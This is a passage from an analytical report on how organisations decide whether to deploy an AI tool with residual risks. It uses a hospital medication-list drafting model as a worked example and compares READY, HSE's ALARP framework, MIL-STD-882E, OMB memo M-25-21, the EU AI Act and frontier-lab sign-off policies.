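The hospital needs good evidence that the catch rate is well above 70%, though not an exact figure, and it doesn't yet have that evidence. The calculation also treats every potentially lethal error as equally likely to kill. If the model's errors were three times as likely to kill as the manual ones, its advantage would disappear even at a 90% catch rate.

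Weighing can also favour going ahead over revising. At a 90% catch rate, each month of delay leads to about one more potentially lethal error than deploying would, so a three-month revision would lead to about three more. If the revision then halved the model's error rate, it would prevent about three a year and take a year to make up for the delay. Deploying now and making the same fix while the model is in use would be better still, provided the hospital actually made it.

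### READY's formal model

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out a formal version of this approach in *READY or Not*. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) evaluates an AI system together with an oversight policy, the rule for which AI outputs a person reviews and which ones staff use directly. Whether a model qualifies can therefore depend on the policy.

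The organisation first defines a success test for a single case. The result, *u*, is 1 if the case meets every condition and 0 if it doesn't. At the hospital, a case would succeed if the patient went home with an acceptable list. The reliability *R* of a policy *π* is the expected value of *u*, or the share of cases that would succeed in the long run. The organisation sets a target *Y* for *R*.

Because *u* counts a missing end date and a lethal dose as the same failure, READY allows an optional limit on severe losses. The organisation gives each case a loss *L* according to how bad the outcome is, chooses a way *ρ* of measuring the risk of large losses, and sets a maximum *B*. If *Π* is the list of policies it is considering, those that meet both requirements are:

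$$\mathcal{F}=\{\pi\in\Pi : R(\pi)\ge Y \ \text{ and } \ \rho(L^{\pi})\le B\}$$

The organisation then chooses the cheapest policy in this set, counting the cost of running the AI and the cost of human oversight:

$$\pi^{\star}\in\arg\min_{\pi\in\mathcal{F}} C(\pi)$$

If the set is empty, no policy on the list is good enough, which is the formal equivalent of "stop". The organisation could still improve the model or think of another policy and repeat the exercise.

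Suppose the hospital wants at least 95% of lists to be acceptable and no more than 0.2%, the present rate, to contain a potentially lethal error. In this invented example, 80% of the potentially lethal errors occur in the 30% of drafts that include a high-risk drug, while ordinary errors occur evenly across all drafts. Pharmacists correct nine in ten errors of either kind in the drafts they review.

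| Oversight policy | Reviews a year | Acceptable lists | Potentially lethal errors reaching patients each year | Meets both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 96.0% | 67 (0.67%) | No |
| Review high-risk drugs only | 3,000 | 97.4% | 19 (0.19%) | Yes |
| Review every draft | 10,000 | 99.6% | 7 (0.07%) | Yes |

The hospital would review only the high-risk drugs, because that is the cheaper of the two policies that qualify. But this policy is barely safer than the manual process, and it lets through 12 more potentially lethal errors a year than full review. Because the model selects the cheapest policy that meets the limits, a loose limit gives the hospital little protection. If the limit were 0.1%, only full review would qualify, and at 0.05% no policy would.

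A supporter of a hard stop could use the same model with a limit of zero, which would exclude all three policies. The model therefore doesn't settle the dispute, but it reduces much of it to a disagreement over *B*, which the hospital would have to write down.

Under READY, the organisation also tests whether its chosen policy works on new cases. It selects the policy using one set of cases, freezes it, and tries it on another set. The policy qualifies only if a cautious estimate of its reliability, which allows for chance, meets the target. If the policy fails, the organisation can't adjust it and retest it on the same cases. Chatrath and colleagues' trial, on audits of patient records, used only the reliability target, so it didn't test how well the limit on severe losses works.

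### Conditional Value at Risk

The limit in the hospital example was on the probability of a severe error. Chatrath and colleagues also describe a limit on Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases. The organisation decides what share of cases counts as the worst, such as 5%.

For example, two workflows might each handle 100 cases. Workflow A makes 50 minor errors with a loss of 2 each, and workflow B makes one severe error with a loss of 100. Both have an average loss of 1 per case. The CVaR here is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which is five cases. In workflow A, all five have a loss of 2, so the CVaR is 2. In workflow B, one has a loss of 100 and the other four have no loss, so the CVaR is 20. If the CVaR limit is 10, workflow A passes and workflow B fails.

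If the limit is 25, workflow B also passes, despite its severe error. The outcome depends on the loss assigned to that error, the share of cases that count as the worst, and the limit. Chatrath and colleagues require the organisation to fix all three before it sees the results. They also require a cautious upper estimate of the CVaR to stay within the limit. If the test contains too few bad cases for a useful estimate, the result is "insufficient evidence", and the organisation must not relax the limit to pass. The hospital could easily get this result, since the worst 1% of its 300 drafts is only three drafts.

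### The ceiling in Britain's safety rules

If weighing is the only test, any risk is acceptable when the benefits are large enough. HSE rejects this, holding that society regards some risks as unacceptable because harm is too likely or because the consequences would be too extreme, however unlikely. But it also acknowledges that relying only on a maximum level of risk can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and impose costs out of proportion to the benefits.

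HSE therefore combines a ceiling with weighing and sorts risks into three regions:

- **Unacceptable:** HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless someone can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
- **Tolerable:** people put up with the risk in return for the benefits, provided that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
- **Broadly acceptable:** the risk is so small that HSE would not usually ask for more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable.

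For risks of death, HSE gives these figures:

| Guideline | Level |
|---|---|
| Upper limit for a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Upper limit for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Boundary of the broadly acceptable region | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Upper limit for an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |

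HSE treats these as guidelines to apply with common sense, and says the limits for individuals rarely matter in practice because most British industries stay well below them. The framework originated in Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to HSE, Layfield recommended guidelines on tolerable risk and argued that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, which would give the people exposed to a risk a say in where the limit is set.

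HSE did not design the limits for patients, who benefit from the care that puts them at risk, but the limits show how a ceiling could affect the hospital. Suppose one in ten potentially lethal errors that reach a patient is fatal, and each patient goes home once a year. With full review, a patient's yearly risk of dying from such an error would be about 0.7 in 10,000, just under the limit for the public. Under the manual process it would be 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. A ceiling can therefore count against the existing process as well as the new one.

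Below the ceiling, ALARP requires more than improving on the old process. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for staff who assess major chemical sites, reduces the test to two questions for the operator: what more could I do to reduce the risk, and why have I not done it? The operator must adopt a reasonable measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. It mentions a suggestion that, for the highest tolerable risks, the cost might have to reach ten times the benefit before an operator could refuse a measure.

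This test would rule out the cheap oversight policy in the READY example. If a review costs £10, moving from partial to full review would cost the hospital £70,000 a year and prevent about 1.2 deaths, worth nearly £2 million on HSE's figure, so the hospital would have no case for refusing. Another safeguard that cost £250,000 a year and prevented 0.1 deaths, worth £165,000, would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP the hospital might still have to adopt it, because the cost is only about 1.5 times the benefit.

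How far to favour safety is still disputed in the British nuclear industry. A taskforce on nuclear regulation complained of an overly conservative culture. It wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to set the national standard for tolerable risk, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In March 2026 the UK Government promised an independent panel to review how people in the nuclear sector interpret HSE's framework. It also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

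### Benefits and risks in medical device rules

The medical device standard ISO 14971 considers benefits at a different point. In its preview of the 2019 edition, AAMI (2019), a US standards body for medical technology, describes a process for identifying hazards, estimating and controlling risks, and monitoring the controls. According to a summary by DocMCP, the standard does not set acceptable risk levels, so manufacturers must set their own criteria.

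Mitigon's *ISO 14971:2019*, a software vendor's guide, says that if a risk remains above the manufacturer's criteria and reducing it further is not practicable, the manufacturer must assess whether the medical benefits outweigh it. Outsourced Pharma (2021) notes that this step, in clause 7.4, covers only individual risks that are unacceptable. Clause 8 also requires manufacturers to weigh the overall residual risk of every device against its benefits.

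This is a softer ceiling than HSE's. Under HSE's framework, benefits normally stop counting once a risk is above the ceiling, whereas under clause 7.4 the manufacturer starts to consider them at that point. But the manufacturer must try to reduce the risk first. If the hospital followed the same order, it could not use the 13 errors a year it hopes to prevent to justify skipping an easy fix.

EU law is stricter than the standard. *Risk Management for MDR*, a guide to the EU's Medical Device Regulation by the consultancy NAMSA, explains that manufacturers must reduce even negligible risks as far as possible and include them in the benefit-risk analysis.

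### Amazon's advice on unmet release criteria

The *Responsible AI Lens* (2025) from Amazon Web Services describes the goal of responsible AI as maximising benefits and minimising risks. Under its guidance, *Address unmet release criteria*, a team chooses a strategy for each unmet criterion and documents the limitations it can't fully address. The team then holds stakeholder reviews to reassess whether the business objectives still support release, given the remaining risks.

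If the hospital had a criterion of "no potentially lethal drafts", the two errors would therefore lead to a discussion. The team might assign such errors to pharmacist review, record that nobody has measured how often pharmacists catch them, and ask doctors, pharmacists and managers whether the release was still worthwhile. The entry names no type of failure that would rule out release. It also doesn't explain what to do if the business objectives support release but patients' representatives object.

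AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* advises teams to look for cases where limiting one harm would worsen another or reduce a benefit, reconsider their thresholds in light of their priorities, and record the final thresholds with the reasons. For example, a team might accept lower accuracy to protect privacy. A written record makes a bad trade-off easier to challenge later. But unlike READY, the entry doesn't require teams to set the thresholds before seeing the results, so the hospital could follow the advice and still loosen its criterion to fit the two errors. AWS rates skipping this step as a high risk to the team's own project or business.

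AWS describes the lens as a set of considerations, not requirements, and warns against using it as a compliance checklist. AWS also sells the computing services that many customers use to run their AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in those systems being deployed. The lens is therefore better evidence of how a large company approaches unmet criteria than of how a hospital should approach them.

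### When the people harmed are not the people who benefit

The total number of potentially lethal errors can fall while the risk to some patients rises. Suppose 200 of the hospital's 10,000 patients take methotrexate and all of the model's lethal errors affect them. Even if pharmacists caught nine in ten of these errors, about 7 of the 200 patients would receive a potentially lethal list each year. If the manual process has the same 0.2% error rate for them as for everyone else, the expected number today is 0.4. The hospital's total would fall from 20 to 7, but these patients' risk would be about 17 times as high.

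Supporters of weighing can reply that the hospital should do the calculation for each group. It would then keep the manual process for the 200 patients on methotrexate and use the model for the other 9,800. In this example, the total would fall to about 0.4 errors a year and nobody's risk would rise. This is a good reply if the hospital knows which patients are in danger, but two errors in a test are weak evidence of that.

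A low average risk doesn't always satisfy regulators either. In the late 1990s, the annual risk of death from gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below the boundary of HSE's broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action and publicised the need for annual safety checks, because unscrupulous landlords were avoiding the cost of simple checks and leaving their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

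The HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires companies to count any risk that a safety measure transfers to other people. For instance, storing a chemical in drums instead of in bulk may protect the neighbours but endanger the workers who change the drums. Counting both risks makes the transfer visible, but a large gain for the neighbours could still outweigh a serious danger to the workers unless there is also a limit on each person's risk.

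The objection is harder to answer when the benefit is money. If pharmacists caught only 60% of the lethal errors, about 27 a year would reach patients, seven more than now. A hospital that converted everything into pounds could still deploy the model if the staff savings were large enough, and the patients who received those extra seven lists would get little or nothing in return. The hospital can avoid this by weighing lethal errors only against other lethal errors and setting a maximum for each group of patients. It would then use savings only to choose between options that pass.

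### Guessing the probability of a rare disaster

The model's error rate and the pharmacists' catch rate are both uncertain, and the hospital's calculation also relies on a manual error rate that is only as accurate as the hospital's records of its own mistakes. If the model's true error rate were twice as high and pharmacists caught 80% of the errors, both plausible changes, about 27 errors a year would reach patients and the manual process would be safer. Device manufacturers face the same problem, and ISO's (2020) guidance on ISO 14971 includes a section on risks whose probability cannot be estimated.

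Supporters of weighing reply that a manager who refuses to estimate the risk and keeps the manual process is still guessing that it is safer than the model, and may have no better evidence for that guess. Those who do estimate the risk can use cautious figures instead of best guesses. The Open University explains that a one-in-a-million risk estimate is an upper bound, so the actual risk is likely to be much lower and could be zero.

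Another option is to work backwards from the break-even point, as with the 70% catch rate. Finding out whether pharmacists catch clearly more than 70% of lethal errors is easier than establishing the exact share. Chatrath and colleagues similarly calculate the lowest success rate for human review at which a policy still qualifies.

These replies are convincing for the hospital, which handles enough cases to learn how often things go wrong. They are much weaker for a failure that might happen once in 20 years and kill 50 people. A few hundred tests would give an upper bound on its probability that is far too high to be useful, and nobody could check whether the true probability was below the break-even point.

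In such cases it may be better to ask whether there is a safer way to do the same job. British regulations banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because exposure was so hard to control. HSE explains that the ban was still in force in 2001 partly because industry had accepted alternatives, which made the effort of controlling the risk disproportionate. An organisation can make that kind of comparison without a precise probability. The comparison would count heavily against a dangerous AI tool with a safe substitute, but less heavily against the hospital's model, because its existing substitute leads to 20 potentially lethal errors a year.

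## The view that a named official should accept the remaining risk

Both other views depend on someone's judgement. For a hard stop, someone has to list the failures that count as critical. To weigh failures against benefits, someone has to set the maximum loss and guess how many errors the pharmacists will catch. Supporters of the third view want that person to be a named official who accepts or refuses the remaining risk in writing.

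### The case for a signature

A test can only produce an estimate, and nobody at the hospital has measured how many errors the pharmacists catch. People who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether the hospital has enough evidence to put patients at risk, so the hospital needs a way to decide and a record of who decided.

Having to sign may also make people more careful. A medical director who must sign off on a risk of lethal errors has a strong reason to ask what evidence shows that pharmacists catch nine in ten. Without a required signature, no particular person has that reason. And if a patient dies, investigators can see what the signer knew at the time.

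Supporters usually add that graver risks should go to more senior people. A project lead may have promised a launch date, and probably can't hire more pharmacists. A chief executive can delay the launch, pay for a fix or cancel the project, and can also see the hospital's other risks. Having to face the chief executive gives the team a reason to make the system safer first. (It also gives them a reason to rate the risk lower than it is.)

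An official can respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. If an epidemic left the hospital with half its doctors, the manual process might become far more dangerous than the model. A hard stop written before the epidemic would still block deployment, but an official could accept the model's risk for a month.

These arguments are plausible, but they are mostly about incentives. The military and civilian rules that put them into practice contain no evidence that signed decisions turn out better than unsigned ones.

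### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out a detailed version of this arrangement for hazards in defence systems, including their software. A team lists each hazard, rates the mishap it could cause, looks for ways to reduce the risk and checks that they work. An official then accepts the remaining risk, and the team tracks it as long as the system is in service.

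The team first places the mishap in one of four severity classes. These are the criteria for harm to people and for financial loss:

| Severity class | The mishap could result in |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
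| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days, or a loss under $100,000 |

The hospital called potentially lethal errors critical failures, but in this standard they are Catastrophic, and Critical is the second-worst class. The class depends on what a mishap *could* cause, so a dose that might kill is Catastrophic even if most patients would survive it.

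The team then estimates the probability of the mishap and reads the risk level from a matrix. The standard defines the probability levels in words, and an appendix gives numerical bands as an example:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
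| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard into this level.

The appropriate authority must accept the risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. For Serious and High risks, a "user representative" must also formally agree. For the life of the system, the government keeps the documents that supported the decision and a record of the exact configuration the official accepted.

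Acceptance can also expire. If accident reports or user feedback show that a risk is higher than the team thought, an official has to accept the revised risk. According to a 2012 presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, an acceptance is valid only for a particular system configuration and set of operating conditions. A hospital that followed this rule would need a new signature whenever its vendor replaced the model, which could be several times a year.

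The Department of Defense standard sets no upper limit on the risk an official may accept, whereas the British framework normally rules out an activity above a certain level of risk. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The team must try to eliminate each hazard, or reduce its risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. If the risk is still Catastrophic and Frequent, a sufficiently senior official may accept it.

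### Who signs in the US military

MIL-STD-882E leaves the choice of officials to a separate instruction. The 2012 text refers to DoD Instruction 5000.02, but anyone who looks there now will not find the list. A table in the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), the successor to that instruction, shows that the rules on systems engineering have moved to DoD Instruction 5000.88. The officials are in section 3.6 of the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020):

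| Risk level | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who is the top acquisition official of a military service or agency, or the defense acquisition executive |
| Serious | An official at the level of programme executive officer, who oversees a portfolio of programmes |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager |

These rules appear to be current. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of instructions from the Department of War (formerly Defense), still included 5000.88 in early September 2026 and showed no changes to it since 2020. The department did amend 5000.02 in April 2026. The standard received its first set of changes in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists that version as the latest. Its scope statement now refers to the "applicable" instruction in the 5000 series rather than to 5000.02 specifically.

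The job titles are changing, though. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace programme executive offices. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) reports that he described each of these executives as "the single accountable official". The Air Force gave all its programme executive officers the new title from 4 July 2026. *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (AFACPO, 2026) treats the two titles as synonyms in the service's process guide until the underlying policies are updated. A Serious risk in an Air Force programme would therefore presumably go to a portfolio acquisition executive.

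### The hospital in the matrix

Suppose the hospital copies this system, so that the chief executive accepts High risks, the medical director accepts Serious ones, and the project lead accepts the rest. For illustration, the hospital treats the share of cases with a potentially lethal error as the probability of the mishap.

| Situation | Rate per case | Probability level | If Catastrophic | If Critical |
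|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with no review | 0.67% | Occasional | High: chief executive | Serious: medical director |
| Pharmacists catch 50% of errors | 0.33% | Occasional | High: chief executive | Serious: medical director |
| Pharmacists catch 90% of errors | 0.067% | Remote | Serious: medical director | Medium: project lead |
| Present manual process | 0.2% | Occasional | High: chief executive | Serious: medical director |

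The project lead could keep the decision by assuming that pharmacists catch 90% of the errors, which moves it from the chief executive to the medical director, and then reclassifying the errors as Critical, which moves it to the project lead. The reclassification would break the standard's definitions, because the errors could kill someone. The assumption might be right, but the hospital has no measurement to support it.

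Pharmacists would have to catch more than 85% of the lethal errors to bring a Catastrophic risk down from High to Serious, but the new workflow becomes safer than the manual process at a catch rate of 70%. At 80%, the model would therefore be an improvement but would still need the chief executive's signature, because the matrix rates each system without comparing it to the one it replaces. The manual process is also a High risk on this scale, though the hospital may never have asked anyone to sign for it. A chief executive who has to sign for the model should probably see the two ratings side by side.

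If the hospital keeps the Catastrophic label, pharmacist review alone is very unlikely to lower the risk enough for the project lead to have authority to accept it. The rate would have to fall below one in a million, so pharmacists could miss no more than about one in 6,700 lethal errors.

The choice of unit affects who signs as much as the label does. The appendix to MIL-STD-882E allows a programme to count mishaps per missile firing, flight hour, mile driven or year of service, among other units. With a 90% catch rate, the probability that a potentially lethal list reaches a patient at the hospital is 0.067% per case, and the medical director signs. But the probability that at least one reaches a patient during a year is over 99%. Measured per year, the probability is therefore Frequent and the risk High, so the chief executive signs.

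The risk level also depends on what counts as the mishap. Strictly speaking, a wrong list is a hazard and the patient's death is the mishap. If one in ten potentially lethal errors is fatal, the probability of death is 0.067% per case before a pharmacist reads the list. The risk then starts at Serious, so it never goes to the chief executive.

The standard requires each programme to document its numerical definitions of probability, which at least makes these choices visible. The hospital would do better to set the definitions before the test, because afterwards everyone will know which official would have to sign under each one.

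### Why software gets separate treatment

The Department of Defense warns against assessing software risk by severity and probability alone. Software is usually specific to one application, so past data is a poor guide to how often a given function will fail, whereas engineers can often estimate a valve's failure rate from the records of similar valves.

The standard therefore combines severity with how much control the software has. Its control categories run from autonomous software, which nobody can interrupt in time to prevent a mishap, to software with no effect on safety. Together they give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how much analysis and testing the software needs.

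The categories were written with machinery in mind, and a tool that drafts medication lists doesn't fit them neatly. The semi-autonomous category is arguably the closest, because an independent safeguard has time to intervene but the system has no redundant safeguards. Combined with Catastrophic severity, this category gives an index of 1, the most demanding level. The hospital would have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing.

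A hospital that rents a language model from a vendor probably can't do that. Even if it could read the code, it would learn little about which doses the model gets wrong. Under the standard, a programme that doesn't complete the tasks for index 1 must document the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal request to accept a High risk. At the hospital, the decision would go to the chief executive however well the model had done in the test.

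An appendix offers another way to rate software faults, which is to count the independent safeguards that remain when the fault occurs. If a fault could lead to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, the rating is:

- **High** if no independent safeguard remains
- **Serious** if one remains
- **Medium** if two remain
- **Low** if three remain

A safeguard can be an automatic interlock or a human action. If a pharmacist were the only safeguard between the draft and the patient, the hospital's risk would be Serious. An independent automatic check of every dose would lower it to Medium, and the project lead could then accept it.

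This method is useful when nobody knows the probabilities, but it gives the same credit to a pharmacist who catches half the errors as to one who catches nearly all of them. The main text of the standard gives less weight to human safeguards. It ranks ways of reducing risk by effectiveness, from design changes at the top to procedures and training at the bottom. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, a programme should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. A pharmacist's review is a procedure, so a hospital with no other safeguard would be going against the standard's advice.

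### M-25-21 and the lowest appropriate level

The rules for AI in US civilian agencies treat seniority differently. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) is a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies, dated 3 April 2025, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency management for the president. The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk management practices.

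The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on, for example, health, safety or civil rights. OMB presumes that AI used for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment is high-impact.

If the hospital belonged to a federal agency such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, its drafting tool would probably count as high-impact. Human oversight doesn't by itself take a tool out of that category. The project team could still argue that the pharmacist's judgement is the real basis for each list, because OMB accepts that an AI tool can be part of a process in a high-impact field without being a principal basis for the decisions. An official who wants to rebut the presumption that the tool is high-impact must do so in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can reopen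 the question at any time.

For high-impact AI, an agency must follow minimum practices. Before deployment, it must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, prepare plans to reduce the risks, and complete an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. Where appropriate, people affected by AI-enabled decisions should be able to get a timely human review and appeal, and users and the public should be able to give feedback.

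The impact assessment compares the AI's expected benefits with the agency's existing process and covers the potential impacts of using the AI and of not using it. The hospital would therefore have to compare the model's errors with the 20 a year from the manual process. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system then reviews the assessment and points out any concerns or gaps. The agency must pass these comments to the person who will accept the risk, and that person then signs.

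The reviewer has no veto. If the reviewer wrote that nobody had measured the pharmacists' catch rate, the official could read the comment and sign anyway. But the comment would stay in the file, so the official couldn't later claim not to have known.

Under OMB memo M-25-21, agencies must enable "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk. OMB encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for the outcome of the work that the AI supports. In the US military, more senior people decide whether to accept more serious risks. M-25-21 doesn't set a similar rule, and one of its stated aims is to remove bureaucratic bottlenecks.

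There is a reasonable case for letting local officials sign. The head of the hospital's pharmacy knows far more about medication errors than the head of the Department of Veterans Affairs, who would have to rely on a summary. A department with hundreds of AI tools would also soon overload its leaders if they had to sign for each one. But the official accountable for the outcome may also be the one who most wants to launch. The word "appropriate" allows a compromise, and OMB encourages agencies to develop their own practices. The department could let local officials accept ordinary risks and require a national medical official to sign for potentially lethal ones.

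### Discontinuation and waivers

M-25-21 also requires agencies to safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't comply with the minimum practices. They had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place.

This stop rule is about procedure. A missing impact assessment would trigger it even if the model were perfect, but the hospital's two lethal drafts wouldn't if the hospital had tested the model, completed the assessment and obtained the signature. The memorandum also says that an agency must cease using high-impact AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", which is closer to a hard stop on results. But OMB doesn't define "proper", so the official who accepts the risk will often also decide whether the mitigation was good enough.

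A Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system. This requires a written determination, based on a risk assessment of the system and its context, that meeting the requirement would do one of two things:

- increase risks to safety or rights overall, or
- create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations.

The hospital might use the first ground if its manual process had broken down and a month of further testing would endanger more patients than using the model would. The second ground is much broader, because almost any delay impedes something and the agency itself decides which impediments are unacceptable.

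OMB limits this power in several ways. The Chief AI Officer can't delegate it to anyone more junior, must certify each year that every waiver is still valid, and may revoke a waiver at any time. The agency reports each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary with the reasons. (Limited pilots have a separate exemption from the minimum practices.)

These controls are stricter than those on accepting the risk itself. To skip operator training, an agency needs a decision from its Chief AI Officer and a public explanation, but if it completes every step and finds two potentially lethal drafts in 300, it needs only a signature at the lowest appropriate level to accept the risk. The memorandum also makes Chief AI Officers responsible for promoting AI adoption, so the official who grants waivers has a professional interest in the systems being used.

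M-25-21 has no expiry date and requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036, but OMB could replace it before then. OMB replaced the previous memorandum, M-24-10, after about a year. An agency should therefore check for a later memorandum before relying on the details of M-25-21.

### The separate security authorisation

Federal agencies already had a sign-off system for computer security, and M-25-21 leaves it in place. NIST describes it in Special Publication 800-37, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*. An agency chooses security and privacy controls for a system, implements them and has them assessed. A senior "authorising official" then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, authorises the system to operate. The official may delegate much of the preparation but not the decision.

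The Office of Management and Budget states that accepting AI risk is separate from this authorisation and doesn't supersede it. At a federal hospital, the drafting tool could therefore need two signatures. The authorising official would consider whether an intruder could steal or alter patient records, and the official who accepts the AI risk would consider whether the model might list a weekly drug as a daily one.

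Security authorisation and safety acceptance are easy to confuse because each involves a file of test results, an independent assessment and a formal acceptance of residual risk. A project lead who says the tool "has its authorisation" may be right about its security even though nobody has accepted the risk of a lethal dose, since a secure model can still write dangerous lists.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

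The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. If the hospital bought its drafting tool from a vendor, the vendor would be the provider and the hospital the deployer. The hospital would be both if it built the tool itself.

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce the risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Like NIST's "A determination is made", the phrase doesn't identify who makes the judgement. The provider has to test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined in advance, but the Act doesn't require a particular official to sign for the remaining risk.

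Article 26 gives the deployer different duties. The hospital would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system's performance. If it had reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger health or safety, it would have to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

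The hospital can always decline to buy the tool, but Article 26 contains no step at which the hospital formally accepts the residual risk. This is a weakness, because the hospital knows things that the vendor doesn't, such as how many pharmacists work at weekends. The vendor might judge the risk acceptable because it assumes that a pharmacist reads every list carefully, but the hospital might not be able to ensure that. A hospital that wanted a named official to accept the risk would have to add the step itself.

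These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, so it would probably apply to the hospital's tool.

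### Sign-off at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on releasing a model and accepts any residual risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the evidence on severe risks and makes a recommendation. A board committee oversees the process.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to deploy, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, before going ahead. Both companies revise these documents, so the details can change from one model to the next.

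Both arrangements send decisions about the gravest risks to the top of the company, as the US military does within its own ranks. But seniority doesn't make a signer independent. A chief executive answers for revenue and competitive position as well as safety, and may have more to gain from a release than anyone else involved. The military rules partly address this by requiring someone else's agreement, but neither company's chief executive needs the agreement of anyone who represents the public.

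### People who never agreed to the risk

The most serious objection to this view is that the official who signs is rarely the person in danger. If the medical director accepts the risk of 7 potentially lethal lists a year, an error that might damage the director's career could kill a patient. Nobody has asked the patients, and most will never learn that anyone made a decision.

Patients didn't agree to the manual process either, and a hospital can't hold a vote on every procedure. But this reply works only if the new risk falls on the same people as the old one. If it falls mainly on a small group, such as the patients on methotrexate, someone ought to speak for them.

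In the US military, the user representative has this role. The representative takes part throughout the life of the system and must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. The Department of Defense requires the representative and the signer to hold equivalent rank, so that it is harder for the signer to overrule the representative. Requiring the representative's agreement is the strongest of the available safeguards because it applies before anyone is exposed and the representative can refuse.

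A hospital would have to choose its representative carefully. When the military puts a system into service, the representative speaks for the system's users. The users of the drafting tool are doctors and pharmacists, so a hospital that copied this definition would leave out the patients. The standard's definition for tests and other events before a system enters service is a better model, because that representative comes from the organisation responsible for the people exposed to the risk. The hospital's equivalent could be a patient advocate with the standing to refuse the medical director.

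Even then, the representative is a command or an agency, so soldiers don't choose who speaks for them. The protection also depends on the risk rating. If the project lead labels the lethal errors Critical and assumes a 90% catch rate, the risk becomes Medium, and the decision no longer needs the medical director's signature or the representative's agreement.

Public summaries offer weaker protection. Under M-25-21, journalists and patients' groups can read why an agency waived a requirement or decided that a use wasn't high-impact, and they can object. But the memorandum requires summaries only for those two kinds of decision, so an agency doesn't have to publish one when an official accepts a risk of lethal errors after completing every required step. Requiring a summary in that case would be a small change, and the public would learn more from it than from a notice that an agency had waived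 a training requirement.

The third reply is to tell the people affected. The Office of Management and Budget requires this only for pilots, in which people should, when possible, get enough notice to choose whether to take part. In ordinary use, agencies must offer human review and appeals when appropriate. An appeal can help someone who has wrongly lost a benefit, but not a patient who has already taken a lethal dose. Article 26 of the EU AI Act goes further for certain high-risk systems that make or assist decisions about people, requiring deployers to tell those people that they are subject to the system.

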